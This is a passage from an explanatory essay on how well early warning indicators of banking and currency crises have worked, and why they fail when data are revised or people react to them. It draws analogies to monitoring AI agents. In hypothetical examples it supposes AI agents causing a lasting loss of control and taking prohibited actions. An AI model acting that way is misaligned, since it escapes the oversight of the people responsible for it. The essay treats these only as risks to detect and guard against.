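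*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* tests timing by calculating a separate AUC for each quarter before a crisis. Growth in national output shows why this is necessary. It had a respectable-looking AUC of 0.75 when any crisis within five years counted as a success, but quarter by quarter it had almost no predictive value until output began to fall just before the crisis. In the final version of the paper (2013), the best indicator at longer horizons was the credit-to-GDP gap, and the best at shorter horizons was the debt service ratio, which measures borrowers' interest and repayments as a share of their income.

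An early warning indicator should be stable. Policymakers tend to change course gradually, so an indicator that repeatedly crosses its threshold is less useful than one that stays on the same side for a while. Policymakers will probably also ignore a signal that nobody can explain, however accurate it has been.

Lead time affects the decision rule through e, the fraction of harm that action prevents. Suppose an AI company needs ten days to move its customers off a faulty system. An alarm three days before the failure might leave time to protect only the most important customers, so e would be small. If the alarm came too late to prevent any harm, e would be zero, and acting on it would not be worthwhile at any threshold. AI systems can act much faster than banks fail, so a company may need to prepare some responses that take only minutes.

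### An AI example with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs AI agents, and the event is a lasting loss of control (level 4 in the severity scale above). The numbers that follow are invented. The chance of the event in any year is 2%. An indicator has a true alarm rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The company can restrict the agents to low-risk work for a year, which costs 1 unit (R = 1) and would prevent half the harm (e = 0.5).

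In 10,000 such years, the event would occur in 200, and the indicator would give an alarm for 160 of them. It would also give an alarm in 980 of the 9,800 calm years. So 160 of 1,140 alarms would be correct, and the chance of the event after an alarm is 14%. The event would also occur in 40 of the 8,860 years without an alarm, a chance of 0.45%.

Whether the company should act depends on C. The table gives the average yearly cost of three policies, including the harm from the event.

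| Cost of the event (C) | Never act | Act only on an alarm | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 12.11 | 11.00 |

When C is 100, acting is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The chance is well above 2% when the alarm sounds and well below it otherwise, so the company should act only on an alarm. Without the indicator, acting and not acting would have the same expected loss. Using the indicator reduces that loss by about 0.69 units a year.

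When C is 1,000, the break-even chance is 0.2%. The chance is 0.45% even when the indicator is silent, so the company should restrict its agents whatever the indicator shows, which makes the restriction an always-on safeguard. When C is 10, the break-even chance is 20%, and the company should ignore the alarm because the chance after an alarm is lower than that. With these numbers, the indicator affects the decision only if C is between about 14 and 443.

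This result depends on the threshold, though. If the company at C = 1,000 lowered its threshold and got a true alarm rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 40%, the chance of an event after silence would fall to 0.10%, and acting only on alarms would cost 10.71 a year, slightly less than always acting. But if the true alarm rate were 90%, the chance after silence would be 0.34% and the company should again act all the time. Telling 90% from 97% would take many past events, and there are none for severe loss of control, so a company in this position has good reason to keep the restriction in place.

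### Disagreement about the inputs

People who study AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but that doesn't always prevent them from agreeing on what to do. With C = 1,000 and the original threshold, someone who puts the yearly chance at 2% would always act. Someone who puts it at 0.5% would act only after an alarm, because an alarm raises that estimate to 3.9% and silence lowers it to 0.11%. These two disagree about quiet years, but could agree in advance to act after an alarm. A third person who puts the chance at 0.02% would not act even then.

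Disagreement about C is harder to resolve. If the event could kill everyone, some people would treat C as almost unlimited. The break-even chance is then close to zero, and the rule justifies any action that might help at all, however expensive. The discussion should then turn to e, because increasing C tenfold lowers the break-even chance as much as making the action ten times more effective, and estimates of effectiveness are just as uncertain. The action might even make things worse. For example, restricting a careful company's agents might send its customers to a less careful one. In that case e is negative, and a larger C strengthens the case against the action.

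The harm done by acting is also uncertain, and it can change. Greenwood and colleagues note that tightening credit does more damage when unemployment is already high. For an AI company, restricting agents disrupts fairly little while staff can still do the work themselves, but disrupts more as they lose practice. If R in the example rose from 1 to 5, the break-even chance at C = 1,000 would rise from 0.2% to 1%, and the company would be better off acting only on an alarm. Frequent false alarms could also reduce e by making staff slower to respond.

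So far the company has had only one possible action. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that a policymaker could take mild action on a looser signal and strong action on a stricter one. In the invented example with C = 100, suppose that extra logging and human review cost 0.02 units and prevent 10% of the harm. They are worthwhile whenever the chance of the event is above 0.2%, so the company should keep them on even when there is no alarm. Suppose that suspending the agents completely costs 5 units and prevents a further 60% of the harm. Suspension is worthwhile only when the chance is above 8.3%, so the company should do it only after an alarm, when the chance is 14%. If better evidence later showed that the chance after an alarm was only 5%, the company would keep the logging and review but no longer suspend its agents after an alarm.

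## How well financial warning indicators have worked

Whether an alarm justifies action depends on how often similar alarms have been right. Economists can easily overstate an indicator's accuracy by testing it on the same crises they used to build it. If they try enough variables and thresholds, some combination will fit the past by luck. Out-of-sample tests avoid this problem by using events that were not used to build the indicator. In these tests, models of currency crises have mostly done poorly. Indicators of banking crises have a better record, although much of it comes from less demanding tests.

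### The Asian crisis of 1997

Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, and others followed. Berg and Pattillo tested three models that researchers had proposed before the crisis. They estimated the models with earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened.

One method Berg and Pattillo tested was the signals method of Kaminsky and colleagues, in the version that turns a weighted sum of signals into a probability of crisis within 24 months. They estimated it with data up to April 1995, because someone working just before the Thai crisis could not yet have known whether a crisis would follow within 24 months of any later date. They then calculated a probability for each of 23 countries in each of the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, which gives 460 forecasts. A crisis followed within 24 months in 122 of these cases.

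| | Alarm when probability is above 25% | Alarm when probability is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 83 | 6 |
| Correct alarms | 31 | 5 |
| False alarms | 52 (63% of alarms) | 1 (17% of alarms) |
| Pre-crisis months with no alarm | 91 of 122 | 117 of 122 |
| Crisis frequency after an alarm | 37% | 83% |
| Crisis frequency after no alarm | 24% | 26% |

At the 25% cutoff, the chance of a crisis rose from 24% to 37% when the model issued an alarm. Alarms were therefore somewhat informative, but most were false, and three quarters of the pre-crisis months had no alarm. The noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.6. At the 50% cutoff, five of the six alarms were correct, but the model issued no alarm in 96% of the pre-crisis months, as is usual with a very strict threshold.

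Berg and Pattillo calculated that the 25% result was unlikely to be luck, but this calculation probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. No country could contribute more than 20 of the 122 months, so they could come from as few as seven crises, and the months before any one crisis tend to look alike.

The model's ranking of 23 countries by predicted risk in 1996 had a correlation of 0.54 with their ranking by pressure on their currencies in 1997, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. But the model ranked Thailand, which had the most severe crisis, only 16th for risk, and Indonesia, which had the third most severe, 18th. The estimated risk for both stayed below 17% throughout 1996, while it was consistently above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which had a crisis in 1997 by the model's definition. The model did better at identifying safe countries.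 India, Bolivia, Uruguay and Israel tied for the lowest predicted risk, and all four were among the nine least affected.

Berg and Pattillo then added the current account balance and the money supply relative to reserves, two variables that economists had considered important before 1997. Thailand moved up to seventh and Indonesia to 11th, and the correlation rose to 0.60. They acknowledge that this is not a pure out-of-sample test, since they chose the additions after the crisis.

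The other two models did worse. Frankel and Rose had built theirs on annual data and defined a crash as a large fall in a currency over a year. Because the Asian currencies fell towards the end of 1997, no country had a crash that year by this definition. Berg and Pattillo could therefore only compare the predictions with the size of each currency's fall, and the correlation of 0.33 could easily have arisen by chance.

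Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco designed the third model to explain which of 20 countries suffered most after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. It accounted for 69% of the variation between them, but it fitted seven coefficients to only 20 countries. With revised data and three more countries, the figure fell to 44%. When Berg and Pattillo applied the model to 1997, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.11. Tornell later changed several details and got good predictions for 1997, but the changed model did poorly when Bussière and Mulder tried it on the crises of 1998. Repeatedly adjusting a model to fit the latest crisis evidently need not improve its predictions of the next one.

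Edison also tested the signals method, using more countries and variables than the original, and found that the Asian economies had shown signs of vulnerability months before July 1997. The system anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998, but it frequently missed crises or predicted ones that did not occur. Edison concluded that such a system can help decide which countries to examine more closely but cannot replace that examination. Berg and Pattillo similarly answered "yes, but not very well" when considering whether currency crises are predictable.

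### Models in live use

Live forecasts test a model more strictly than past events do, because researchers can't make modelling choices that they already know would give a good result. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) reported the performance of several currency crisis models that IMF staff began tracking in 1999. One of the two long-horizon models had performed well compared with guesswork, credit agency ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear, and two private-sector models with short horizons had generally performed poorly.

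A government that ignored the models would have to rely on something else, such as ratings or analysts' judgment. Moody's, for example, gave no warning of the Asian crisis until February 1997, when it changed its outlook for Thailand to negative. It didn't downgrade the other affected countries until the middle of the year or later. At *Anticipating Crises*, an IMF forum in November 2001, Eduardo Borensztein said that models had predicted currency crises much better than ratings or the interest rates on countries' bonds. Borensztein led the IMF's research on these models, so he was not neutral. But the explanation was plausible. Economists thought of Korea as a success story and assumed that it could not get into trouble, while a mechanical calculation would have shown it to be very vulnerable.

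At the same forum, Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank presented the results of the bank's "Alarm Clock" in live use. The model estimated the chance of a large currency fall in the next month in 19 emerging markets. Between January 2000 and late 2001, it gave 48 alarms for a fall of 10% or more, but only six such falls occurred, so at least 42 alarms were false. Garber still considered the performance reasonably good, because trading on the alarms would have earned roughly as much as it had in the data used to build the model. The bank had set the alarm to go off at a probability of only about 2.1%, the threshold that would have been most profitable in the past. An investor can leave a currency and return a month later fairly cheaply, and may gain even if the currency falls by less than 10%. A finance ministry that responded to the same alarms by raising interest rates 48 times to prevent six falls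 would do much more damage.

Kristin Forbes, then at the US Treasury, compared this model with two others, from Credit Suisse First Boston and Goldman Sachs. All three covered the same 16 countries from January to October 2001 and used many of the same variables. In those ten months, all three models ranked the same country in the most vulnerable quarter only four times: Poland in February and March, Turkey in April and Argentina in July. They never all ranked the same country in the least vulnerable quarter. The models' scores were weakly correlated in April, and every correlation was negative in May.

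All three models showed lower average vulnerability in October than in August, even though the attacks of 11 September had worsened the outlook for world trade and raised borrowing costs for many emerging economies. Argentina's average score also fell, and its government defaulted in December. Forbes explained that the models were designed to predict falls in currencies, some as small as 5%, and that many currencies had already fallen by October, making a further fall less likely. As predictors of currency falls, the models were not doing badly, but a government would probably care more about whether a country could still borrow.

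This also suggests a simple check on AI indicators. If several teams claim to measure the same danger but their rankings of companies or models are unrelated, at most one of them can be measuring it well.

### The argument over 2008

The crisis of 2008 reopened the debate. Rose and Spiegel found almost nothing in earlier data that reliably explained which countries suffered most. Frankel and Saravelos found that larger reserves had helped. Both teams were looking for relationships in data from the crisis itself, which is different from making a forecast. The test by Bussière (2013), in a later version of *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, is closer to a forecast, because it kept the formula that Bussière and Mulder had published in 1999:

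predicted pressure = −20.78 + 0.38 × A + 0.28 × D + 1.67 × C

A is the rise in the currency's real value over the previous four years, D is short-term debt as a percentage of reserves, and C is the current account deficit as a percentage of national output. Hungary's short-term debt was 102% of reserves, which adds about 29 points. Its current account deficit of 5.4% adds 9, and the currency's rise accounts for roughly the remaining 8. The prediction was about 24, compared with actual pressure of 16.

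Across the 19 countries in the test, the correlation between predicted and actual pressure was about 0.6, and the rank correlation was 0.42. The five countries with the highest predicted pressure (Turkey, Hungary, Brazil, Poland and Chile) were all among the nine hardest hit. However, the formula gave little warning for Russia, Korea and Mexico, which were the second, fourth and fifth hardest hit. It also predicted that Malaysia would be the safest because of its current account surplus of more than 20% of output, but Malaysia's currency came under moderate pressure.

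The correlation of 0.6 depends heavily on Venezuela, which had both a very low prediction and by far the lowest actual pressure. Without Venezuela, the correlation falls to about 0.4. The formula also underestimated the crisis as a whole, with an average prediction of about −2 against an average outcome of about 14. Bussière suggests that the crisis may have spread between countries in ways that the formula leaves out.

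So the formula still contained useful information ten years after publication, unlike most models from the 1990s. It also did better than a list of the countries hit hardest in earlier crises would have done, because the pressure countries faced in 2008 was unrelated to the pressure they had faced in 1994, 1997 or 1998. But it would have been a poor guide for anyone who could prepare only a few countries.

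### Booms before banking crises

The results for banking crises are more encouraging. Drehmann and Juselius found the credit-to-GDP gap more useful well before a crisis and the debt service ratio more useful closer to one. This makes sense because debts accumulate over years, while repayments become hardest to manage near the end of a boom.

Greenwood and colleagues studied what happens when credit and asset prices rise together, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, with about 51 crises in 1,281 country-years. Credit growth alone was a weak indicator. A one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of private credit, relative to national output, raised the chance of a crisis within three years by only 5.3 percentage points. Credit and prices together were much more informative. The table shows the share of country-years followed by a crisis within three years, with credit and price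 growth measured over the previous three years.

| | Weakest third for asset prices | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business credit growth in the middle fifth | 4.1% | 8.0% | 11.1% |
| Business credit growth in the top fifth | 19.3% | 19.4% | 45.3% |
| Household credit growth in the middle fifth | 11.1% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Household credit growth in the top fifth | 28.3% | 13.1% | 36.8% |

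Asset prices are share prices in the two business rows and house prices in the two household rows. The 45% and 37% in the right-hand column are the chances of a crisis in the business and household "red zones", compared with about 7% in normal times, when neither credit nor asset prices are growing unusually fast. The pattern is clearer for businesses than for households, because rapid household credit growth also carried a fairly high risk when house prices were weak. That last figure comes from fewer than 50 country-years.

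At least one of the two red zones preceded 64% of crises. When a country was in both at once, the chance of a crisis within three years rose by 69 percentage points. But countries were in both zones in only 19 country-years, and several of those belong to the same booms, such as those in Spain and Iceland from 2005 to 2007.

These crises take time to develop. The chance of a crisis within one year was only 13% in the business red zone and 14% in the household red zone. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. If the test had allowed only one year for a crisis to follow, the readings from 2002 to 2005 would all have been false alarms. Even with three years, the 2002 and 2003 readings count as false alarms.

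A country can also have a banking crisis without a boom of its own. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each of the two zones. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in each zone to their model, it estimated a 37% chance of a German crisis within three years, and one began in 2008. This model explained 19% of the variation in whether a crisis followed within three years, compared with about 11% for the model that used only each country's own red zones.

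Some of this success could be hindsight, because Greenwood and colleagues set their cut-offs using the whole period. Whether a reading from 1985 counted as high therefore depended partly on what happened in 2005. When they repeated the analysis with cut-offs based only on data up to each year, being in the business red zone raised the chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 originally. For households, the increase was 24 points instead of 30. Ending the analysis in 2000 hardly changed the business result and made the household result stronger, so the findings do not depend on the 2008 crisis.

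These are good checks, but they can't completely reproduce the position of someone forecasting at the time. Statistical agencies may have revised the data since, and the researchers chose to study credit and asset prices knowing what had happened in 2008. They reply that the theory linking credit booms to crises predates 2008 by decades, which is true and makes the choice less suspicious. The household indicator also had no predictive value in the small sample of developing countries, where it raised the chance of a crisis by only 2 percentage points.

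### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the type of crisis. Investors who could see that a currency was about to fall would sell it immediately, so a widely known signal should not stay useful for long. A speculative attack may also depend on what each investor expects the others to do. Berg and Pattillo give both as reasons to doubt that currency crises are predictable. A credit boom is harder to reverse because households and companies cannot quickly repay years of borrowing, even if they learn that the debts are dangerous.

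A longer horizon also helps, because vulnerabilities are easier to see than triggers. The private models that did badly in live use forecast one to three months ahead, while the red zones cover three years. But horizon can't fully explain the difference, because Berg and Pattillo found that the signals method did about as well at 12 months as at 24.

The tests were also unequal, because the currency models had to forecast a crisis that came after their publication, and no banking result described above passed exactly that test. Before they faced it, the currency models looked good too. Kaminsky and colleagues originally found 12 indicators that were better than guesswork, but when Berg and Pattillo repeated the work with the same 20 countries and years, only eight were. They attributed the difference to revised data and crisis dates that they could not fully reproduce, among other things.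 The red zones may hold up better, since they use only two variables for each sector and survived several changes in method, but their real test will be the booms that have occurred since the paper appeared.

Finally, some tests involved ranking countries, and others involved predicting dates. The German example suggests that an indicator can fail at the first and still succeed at the second, contrary to what Rose and Spiegel assumed. In a worldwide boom, indicators may show that danger is rising almost everywhere but not which countries will suffer most, because the damage spreads through connections that national figures do not measure. Rose and Spiegel's findings on ranking and Greenwood and colleagues' findings on rising danger could therefore both be right.

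### More flexible methods

The signals method discards information, because a reading just past the threshold counts the same as an extreme one. Berg and Pattillo put the same variables into a probit model, which combines the sizes of all the readings into a single probability of a crisis, and generally got better forecasts. They also found little evidence that crossing a particular threshold mattered in itself. The forecast does not need a threshold, though deciding when to act may still require one.

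Machine learning could find a combination like the red zone without a researcher specifying it in advance. A decision tree, for example, can divide country-years by credit growth and then divide each group again by asset prices. Other methods average the results of hundreds of such trees and can handle dozens of variables.

The main obstacle is the shortage of crises. A method that can fit almost any pattern has only fifty-one to learn from, and many of those happened together in 2007 and 2008. Simple statistical models can fail too, as the model that explained the crises after Mexico's so well did in 1997. More flexible methods do not automatically forecast better with data of this kind, and a high score may reflect how researchers set up the test.

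Researchers often test a machine learning method by training it on a random selection of cases and testing it on the rest. This can be badly misleading for financial crises because, as Greenwood and colleagues point out, Sweden in 1988 and Sweden in 1989 are not independent observations, and neither are Sweden and Denmark in 2005. If one of each pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the method can score well because its training data included the same boom. A fairer test would train the method only on earlier years and compare its forecasts for later years with those from a simple rule such as the red zone. AI incident data has the same problem, because many of the records may come from one faulty model or one company.

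### What an indicator can claim

When business credit and share prices have both grown unusually fast for three years, a combination known as a "red zone", a banking crisis has followed within the next three years in a little under half of cases, compared with about 7% in normal times. Under Greenwood and colleagues' assumptions about costs, a strong policy response was worthwhile once the chance of a crisis within three years exceeded roughly 12%. The chance in a red zone is far enough above that threshold to justify action even if the true figure is a good deal lower than the published one. Red zones do not show exactly when a crisis will start or what will trigger it.

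After a warning from the signals method, the chance of a currency crisis rises from 24% to 37%. That is a good reason to examine one country before another, but it would rarely justify an expensive intervention without further evidence.

The absence of a warning justifies even less confidence. In the full sample used by Greenwood and colleagues, a crisis followed within three years in 12% of country-years. In normal times the figure was 7%, so the risk without a boom was still more than half the average. More than a third of crises had no red zone of either kind in the three years before them. An authority that relaxed its basic protections whenever its indicators showed no warning would have been unprepared for many of these crises.

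An AI indicator would have to start with a much smaller claim. Suppose a company measures each of its AI agents weekly and finds that agents with high readings complete a prohibited action in the following month three times as often as the others. The company could reasonably use the readings to decide which agents to inspect, but it could not assume that the same ratio applied to a lasting loss of control, which nobody has yet observed. To support a stronger claim, it would need to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and count the failures along with the successes, as the IMF's staff and Deutsche Bank did.

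## Why indicators stop working when conditions change or people react to them

An indicator can pass every test on past crises and still fail once people rely on it. The latest reading may contain errors that only later data will reveal. The system may have changed, so a reading that used to mean danger now means something else. Or people may react to the indicator, either by preventing the crisis or by improving the reading without reducing the risk. Each of these problems can produce signals with no crisis after them, so they can look identical in the record, but they need different remedies.

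### Measuring a trend before it is complete

The credit-to-GDP gap measures credit against its long-run trend because credit tends to grow faster than output as a financial system develops, so a high ratio of credit to output doesn't show by itself that there is too much lending. Nobody can observe the trend, however, so economists have to estimate it. Basel III uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a formula that draws a smooth curve through an uneven series. If c<sub>t</sub> is the credit ratio in quarter t and μ<sub>t</sub> is the trend, the filter picks the trend that minimises

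Σ (c<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>)² + λ Σ [(μ<sub>t+1</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>) − (μ<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>t−1</sub>)]²

The first sum grows when the trend differs from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter, λ, sets the weight on the second sum. When λ is zero, the trend follows the data exactly and the gap is zero. As λ increases, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists who study ordinary business cycles usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data. Basel III sets it at 400,000, which is roughly 1,600 multiplied by four to the fourth power, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles.

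The filter can use data from before and after a quarter in the middle of a series, but only past data for the latest quarter, so it can't distinguish a temporary boom from the start of a steeper trend. Suppose a country's credit ratio is 100, 102, 104, 106 and 113 in five successive years and, for simplicity, that λ is so large that the trend is a straight line. The table shows how the estimated gap in year 5 changes when two more years of data arrive.

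| Credit ratio in years 6 and 7 | Trend in year 5 | Gap in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 111.0 | +2.0 |
| 120 and 127 (the rise continues) | 114.8 | −1.8 |
| 108 and 110 (the rise reverses) | 108.0 | +5.0 |

The figure for year 5 is still 113, and the gap changes only because the line through the data has tilted. Basel III advises supervisors to consider requiring extra capital when the gap reaches 2 percentage points, so in this example later data could either strengthen the case for acting in year 5 or remove it.

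Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured how much estimates of the US credit-to-GDP gap were later revised. They compared 63 successive editions of the data and found that almost all of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the credit and output figures. This let them study a longer period, from 1980 to 2010, by cutting off the latest edition at each date. With the Basel setting, the final gap had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and the revisions to it had a standard deviation of 4.7. The original and final gaps had opposite signs in 27% of quarters. Several other ways of estimating the trend produced revisions larger than the gap itself.

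The errors were mostly false alarms. Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that supervisors would act when the gap was in the top tenth of its history. Later data confirmed only 40% of the readings that met this threshold. But 91% of the quarters that later data placed in the top tenth had also been there in the data available at the time.

Many of the methods gave signals between 2001 and 2003 that later data did not support. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated how much banks would have cut lending if supervisors had responded by raising capital requirements by two percentage points. The cut would have been $45 billion to $141 billion after a signal in the last quarter of 2001, just as a recession was ending, and $53 billion to $162 billion after one in the second quarter of 2003. The higher figures assume that banks would also have wanted a further percentage point of capital for safety. At the higher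 estimate, lending in 2002 would have shrunk much as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09.

These signals were wrong only when compared with a later estimate of the gap. The US banking crisis began in 2007, a little over four years after the 2003 signal. Drehmann and Juselius would accept that lead time because they want a warning one to five years ahead, but it would fail a test that allows only three years. The 2001 signal was too early by either standard.

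### Whether the gap is still useful

The invented example shows why the final gap may be a poor standard. If the rise continues in years 6 and 7, recalculating the gap for year 5 with the later data makes it negative, even though year 5 may have been a good time to act. A supervisor needs a reading that tends to be high before crises, even if it differs from one calculated years later.

In *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, Drehmann and Yetman (2021) defend the gap on these grounds. They accept the main statistical criticisms of the filter but argue that any measure of excessive credit is only an indicator and should be chosen for how well it predicts. They tested several measures on 41 economies from 1970 to 2017, using only data up to the date of each forecast. The best alternative used a regression to predict each country's credit ratio from values at least five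 years old, and treated the error as the gap. It did slightly better than the filter, but only when they estimated one set of coefficients for all the countries. It did poorly with separate coefficients for each country. In the United States in the early 2000s, for example, the coefficients rose with the boom, so the boom looked less and less unusual.

Around 30% of signals were wrong for every measure. Over ten years, a policymaker who followed any of them mechanically would be wrong for about three years, and the best measure would be right for one extra quarter. Hamilton and Leff (2020) revisited an earlier version of this comparison in *Measuring the Credit Gap*. They were more critical of the filter and concluded that the growth of the credit ratio over five years was a more reliable predictor. That would be a good reason to prefer the simpler measure, but switching to it probably wouldn't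 remove most of the wrong signals.

A credit-to-GDP gap that works on average across many countries can be hard to defend in a single country. Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, examined 43 countries and found that the first estimate of whether credit was above or below trend was later reversed 37% of the time. Revisions continued for more than three years, by which time the usual problem with estimates at the end of a series should have settled. Quast attributes this to the smoothing parameter, λ, which is set so high that the trend is nearly a straight line, and each new quarter of data shifts the whole line, including its distant past. In Brazil, the gap indicated a need for extra capital from 2008 to about 2017, but later estimates for the same years showed credit well below trend. A regulator who had made banks raise capital in that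 period would have struggled to justify the decision afterwards. Quast also notes that the designers of the gap already knew about the US crisis and chose the measure partly because it captured that crisis, so its good record there is weaker evidence than it looks.

Yves Schüler, an economist at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, raised the opposite worry in *On the reference indicator for determining the Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (2019). Policymakers tend to act too late or not at all, which economists call inaction bias. An agreed indicator should help by making inaction harder to excuse. But if that indicator is low while others are high, it gives hesitant policymakers a respectable reason to wait. This is fairly likely with the Basel indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, because its filter emphasises credit cycles of up to 30 years and hides shorter ones. In early 2018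 the US gap was still strongly negative, although lending had recovered. Even so, Lael Brainard, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, said in April 2018 that it might become appropriate to require banks to hold the extra capital. If the next crisis had come about ten years after the last one, the gap might well have given no warning.

For currency crises, the figures themselves can be the problem. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, give the example of a series whose value for 2012 was a forecast of 4.5 in 2011 and 0.2 early the next year. The first official figure was −2.3, and two years later it stood at −6.9. They built warning systems for eight countries in Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe with data up to 2009, and then tested them on 2010 to 2014. One indicator was the change in how many months of imports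 a country's reserves could pay for. At the looser of two thresholds, the results were:

| | Data as they stood in 2015 | Forecasts available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| False alarms | 19 of 26 calm years | 17 of 26 calm years |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The indicator seemed somewhat informative when tested on revised data, but it was hardly better than guesswork when tested on the data a forecaster would have had at the time. Six crises are too few to measure the difference precisely, but its direction is what one would expect. Most tests of early warning systems use revised data.

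### Booms with a good explanation, and new kinds of crisis

Accurate data do not help if the relation between the indicator and the event has changed. When a government lifts controls on lending or sells its state banks, credit can grow rapidly for years because households and companies can now borrow as much as those elsewhere. This growth may be healthy, but it looks like a dangerous boom. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, reviews studies of Central and Eastern Europe, where bank lending had started from a low level after communism. The credit-to-GDP gap signaled excessive credit in several of these countries, but the researchers considered those signals wrong.

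Wezel examined bank losses in 27 EU countries after 2007 and separated out the losses that the recession did not explain. The gap explained these losses better with a lower λ and an adjustment for how much credit a country already had. Such adjustments are reasonable, but they could hide real danger. Wezel also cites research on 21 emerging European economies, where faster growth in credit relative to output between 2003 and 2008 was followed by a larger rise in bad loans. Much of that lending may have been part of catching up with richer countries, but it still went bad. Banks that enter a new market quickly have little experience of their borrowers, which is why liberalisation has often preceded banking crises. A good explanation for a boom is therefore not enough to dismiss the signal. Anyone offering one should also have to show, for example, that lending standards have held up and that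 house prices are not rising along with credit.

Structural change can also produce missed crises. Many early models of currency crises relied on the government's budget. They followed Paul Krugman's 1979 theory, in which a government prints money to cover its deficits while promising a fixed exchange rate, until its reserves run out. Models that gave the budget a large role failed to predict the Asian crisis of 1997, in which private debts owed abroad mattered much more. The lesson came too late for Thailand, but Bussière sees some value in the failure. It helped economists rule out one explanation of the crisis and look for others, which, on this view, sped up the response. A vague judgment that Asia was safe would have taught them less, because they could not have told which assumption was wrong.

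Measures of AI can become outdated in the same way. The AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations made sense when developers improved their models mainly by training them for longer. But developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. If they rely more on this method, a model below the threshold may do things that once required a model far above it. The training total would then be a weaker indicator of danger, even if it were still measured accurately.

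### How people's reactions change the meaning of a measure

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that relationships found in past data are an unreliable guide to a new policy because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose the records show that countries with large foreign reserves rarely have currency crises, so a government promises to keep its reserves high. Companies may then feel safe enough to borrow much more in dollars. The same level of reserves would then offer less protection than it did in the past, when companies had no such promise, even though nobody has cheated.

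Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, is that a statistical relation tends to break down when authorities use it to control something. Bussière also quotes a version by the economist Jón Daníelsson: "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes".

An indicator can stop predicting crises because the danger has fallen or because the indicator no longer captures it. If supervisors respond to every credit boom by making banks safer, booms will no longer lead to crises, and the credit-to-GDP gap will lose its predictive power because the policy has worked. The gap will also lose its predictive power if banks find ways to lend that the statistics do not count, but the danger will remain. The indicator's predictive record is not always enough to tell these cases apart, so analysts also have to find out what the authorities and the banks did.

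### The "impossibility theorem"

Bussière describes an argument that early warning can never succeed, and calls it an "impossibility theorem". It runs as follows:

1. A model correctly detects that a crisis is coming, and gives a warning.
2. The authorities receive the warning in time and believe it.
3. They take action.
4. The action works, so the crisis does not happen.

The record then shows a signal without a crisis, which counts as a false alarm. Each one worsens the model's record. If economists re-estimate the model with the new data, they will find that its indicators no longer predict crises, and may drop the measures that were keeping the country safe.

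Bussière replies that the second and third premises often fail. Few governments trust these models, and their trust declines as they forget the last crisis. After the crises in Turkey and Argentina in the early 2000s, few others occurred for several years, and many researchers moved on to other work. Even a government that believes a warning may not act on it, because raising interest rates or reforming the banks has immediate costs, and voters never see the crisis it prevented. Elections and weak governments cause further delay. In an earlier study, Bussière and Mulder added measures of both to their model of currency crises and found that both had a significant effect.

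These replies show that a model can keep a good record, but only because governments ignore it. Bussière admits this and offers a better answer, a conditional warning that a crisis will come unless the government takes a particular action. If the government acts and no crisis follows, the warning has not been proved wrong.

A conditional warning is weak because its author can excuse any false alarm by pointing to something the government did. Keeping a record of the response helps, but comparing the alarms that prompted action with those that didn't can still mislead. Suppose a model gives 100 alarms, and 40 of them would be followed by a crisis if nobody acted. The authorities act on the 50 that worry them most, and their action prevents half of the crises.

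| | Authorities act | Authorities do not act |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Crises that would happen without action | 30 | 10 |
| Crises that do happen | 15 | 10 |

An analyst who looked only at the totals would conclude that 25% of alarms were correct, when the true figure is 40%. The analyst might also conclude from the two columns that action caused crises, because a crisis followed 30% of the alarms that led to action and 20% of the others. Avoiding both mistakes would require knowing how serious each case looked at the time and comparing cases that looked equally serious.

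If the argument holds in practice, crises should become rarer, the ones that still happen should be ones the model cannot explain, and countries' readings on the indicators should improve. Bussière finds hints of this. Many countries built up their reserves in the 2000s, after economists had linked low reserves to crises, and some countries with large reserves still came under pressure in 2008. But the formula that Bussière and Mulder published in 1999 was still moderately informative in 2008, so reactions to the warnings had evidently not destroyed the old relationships between the indicators and crises. Such reactions do make indicators harder to judge, and the problem grows as governments follow the indicators more closely.

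### Warnings that cause the crisis

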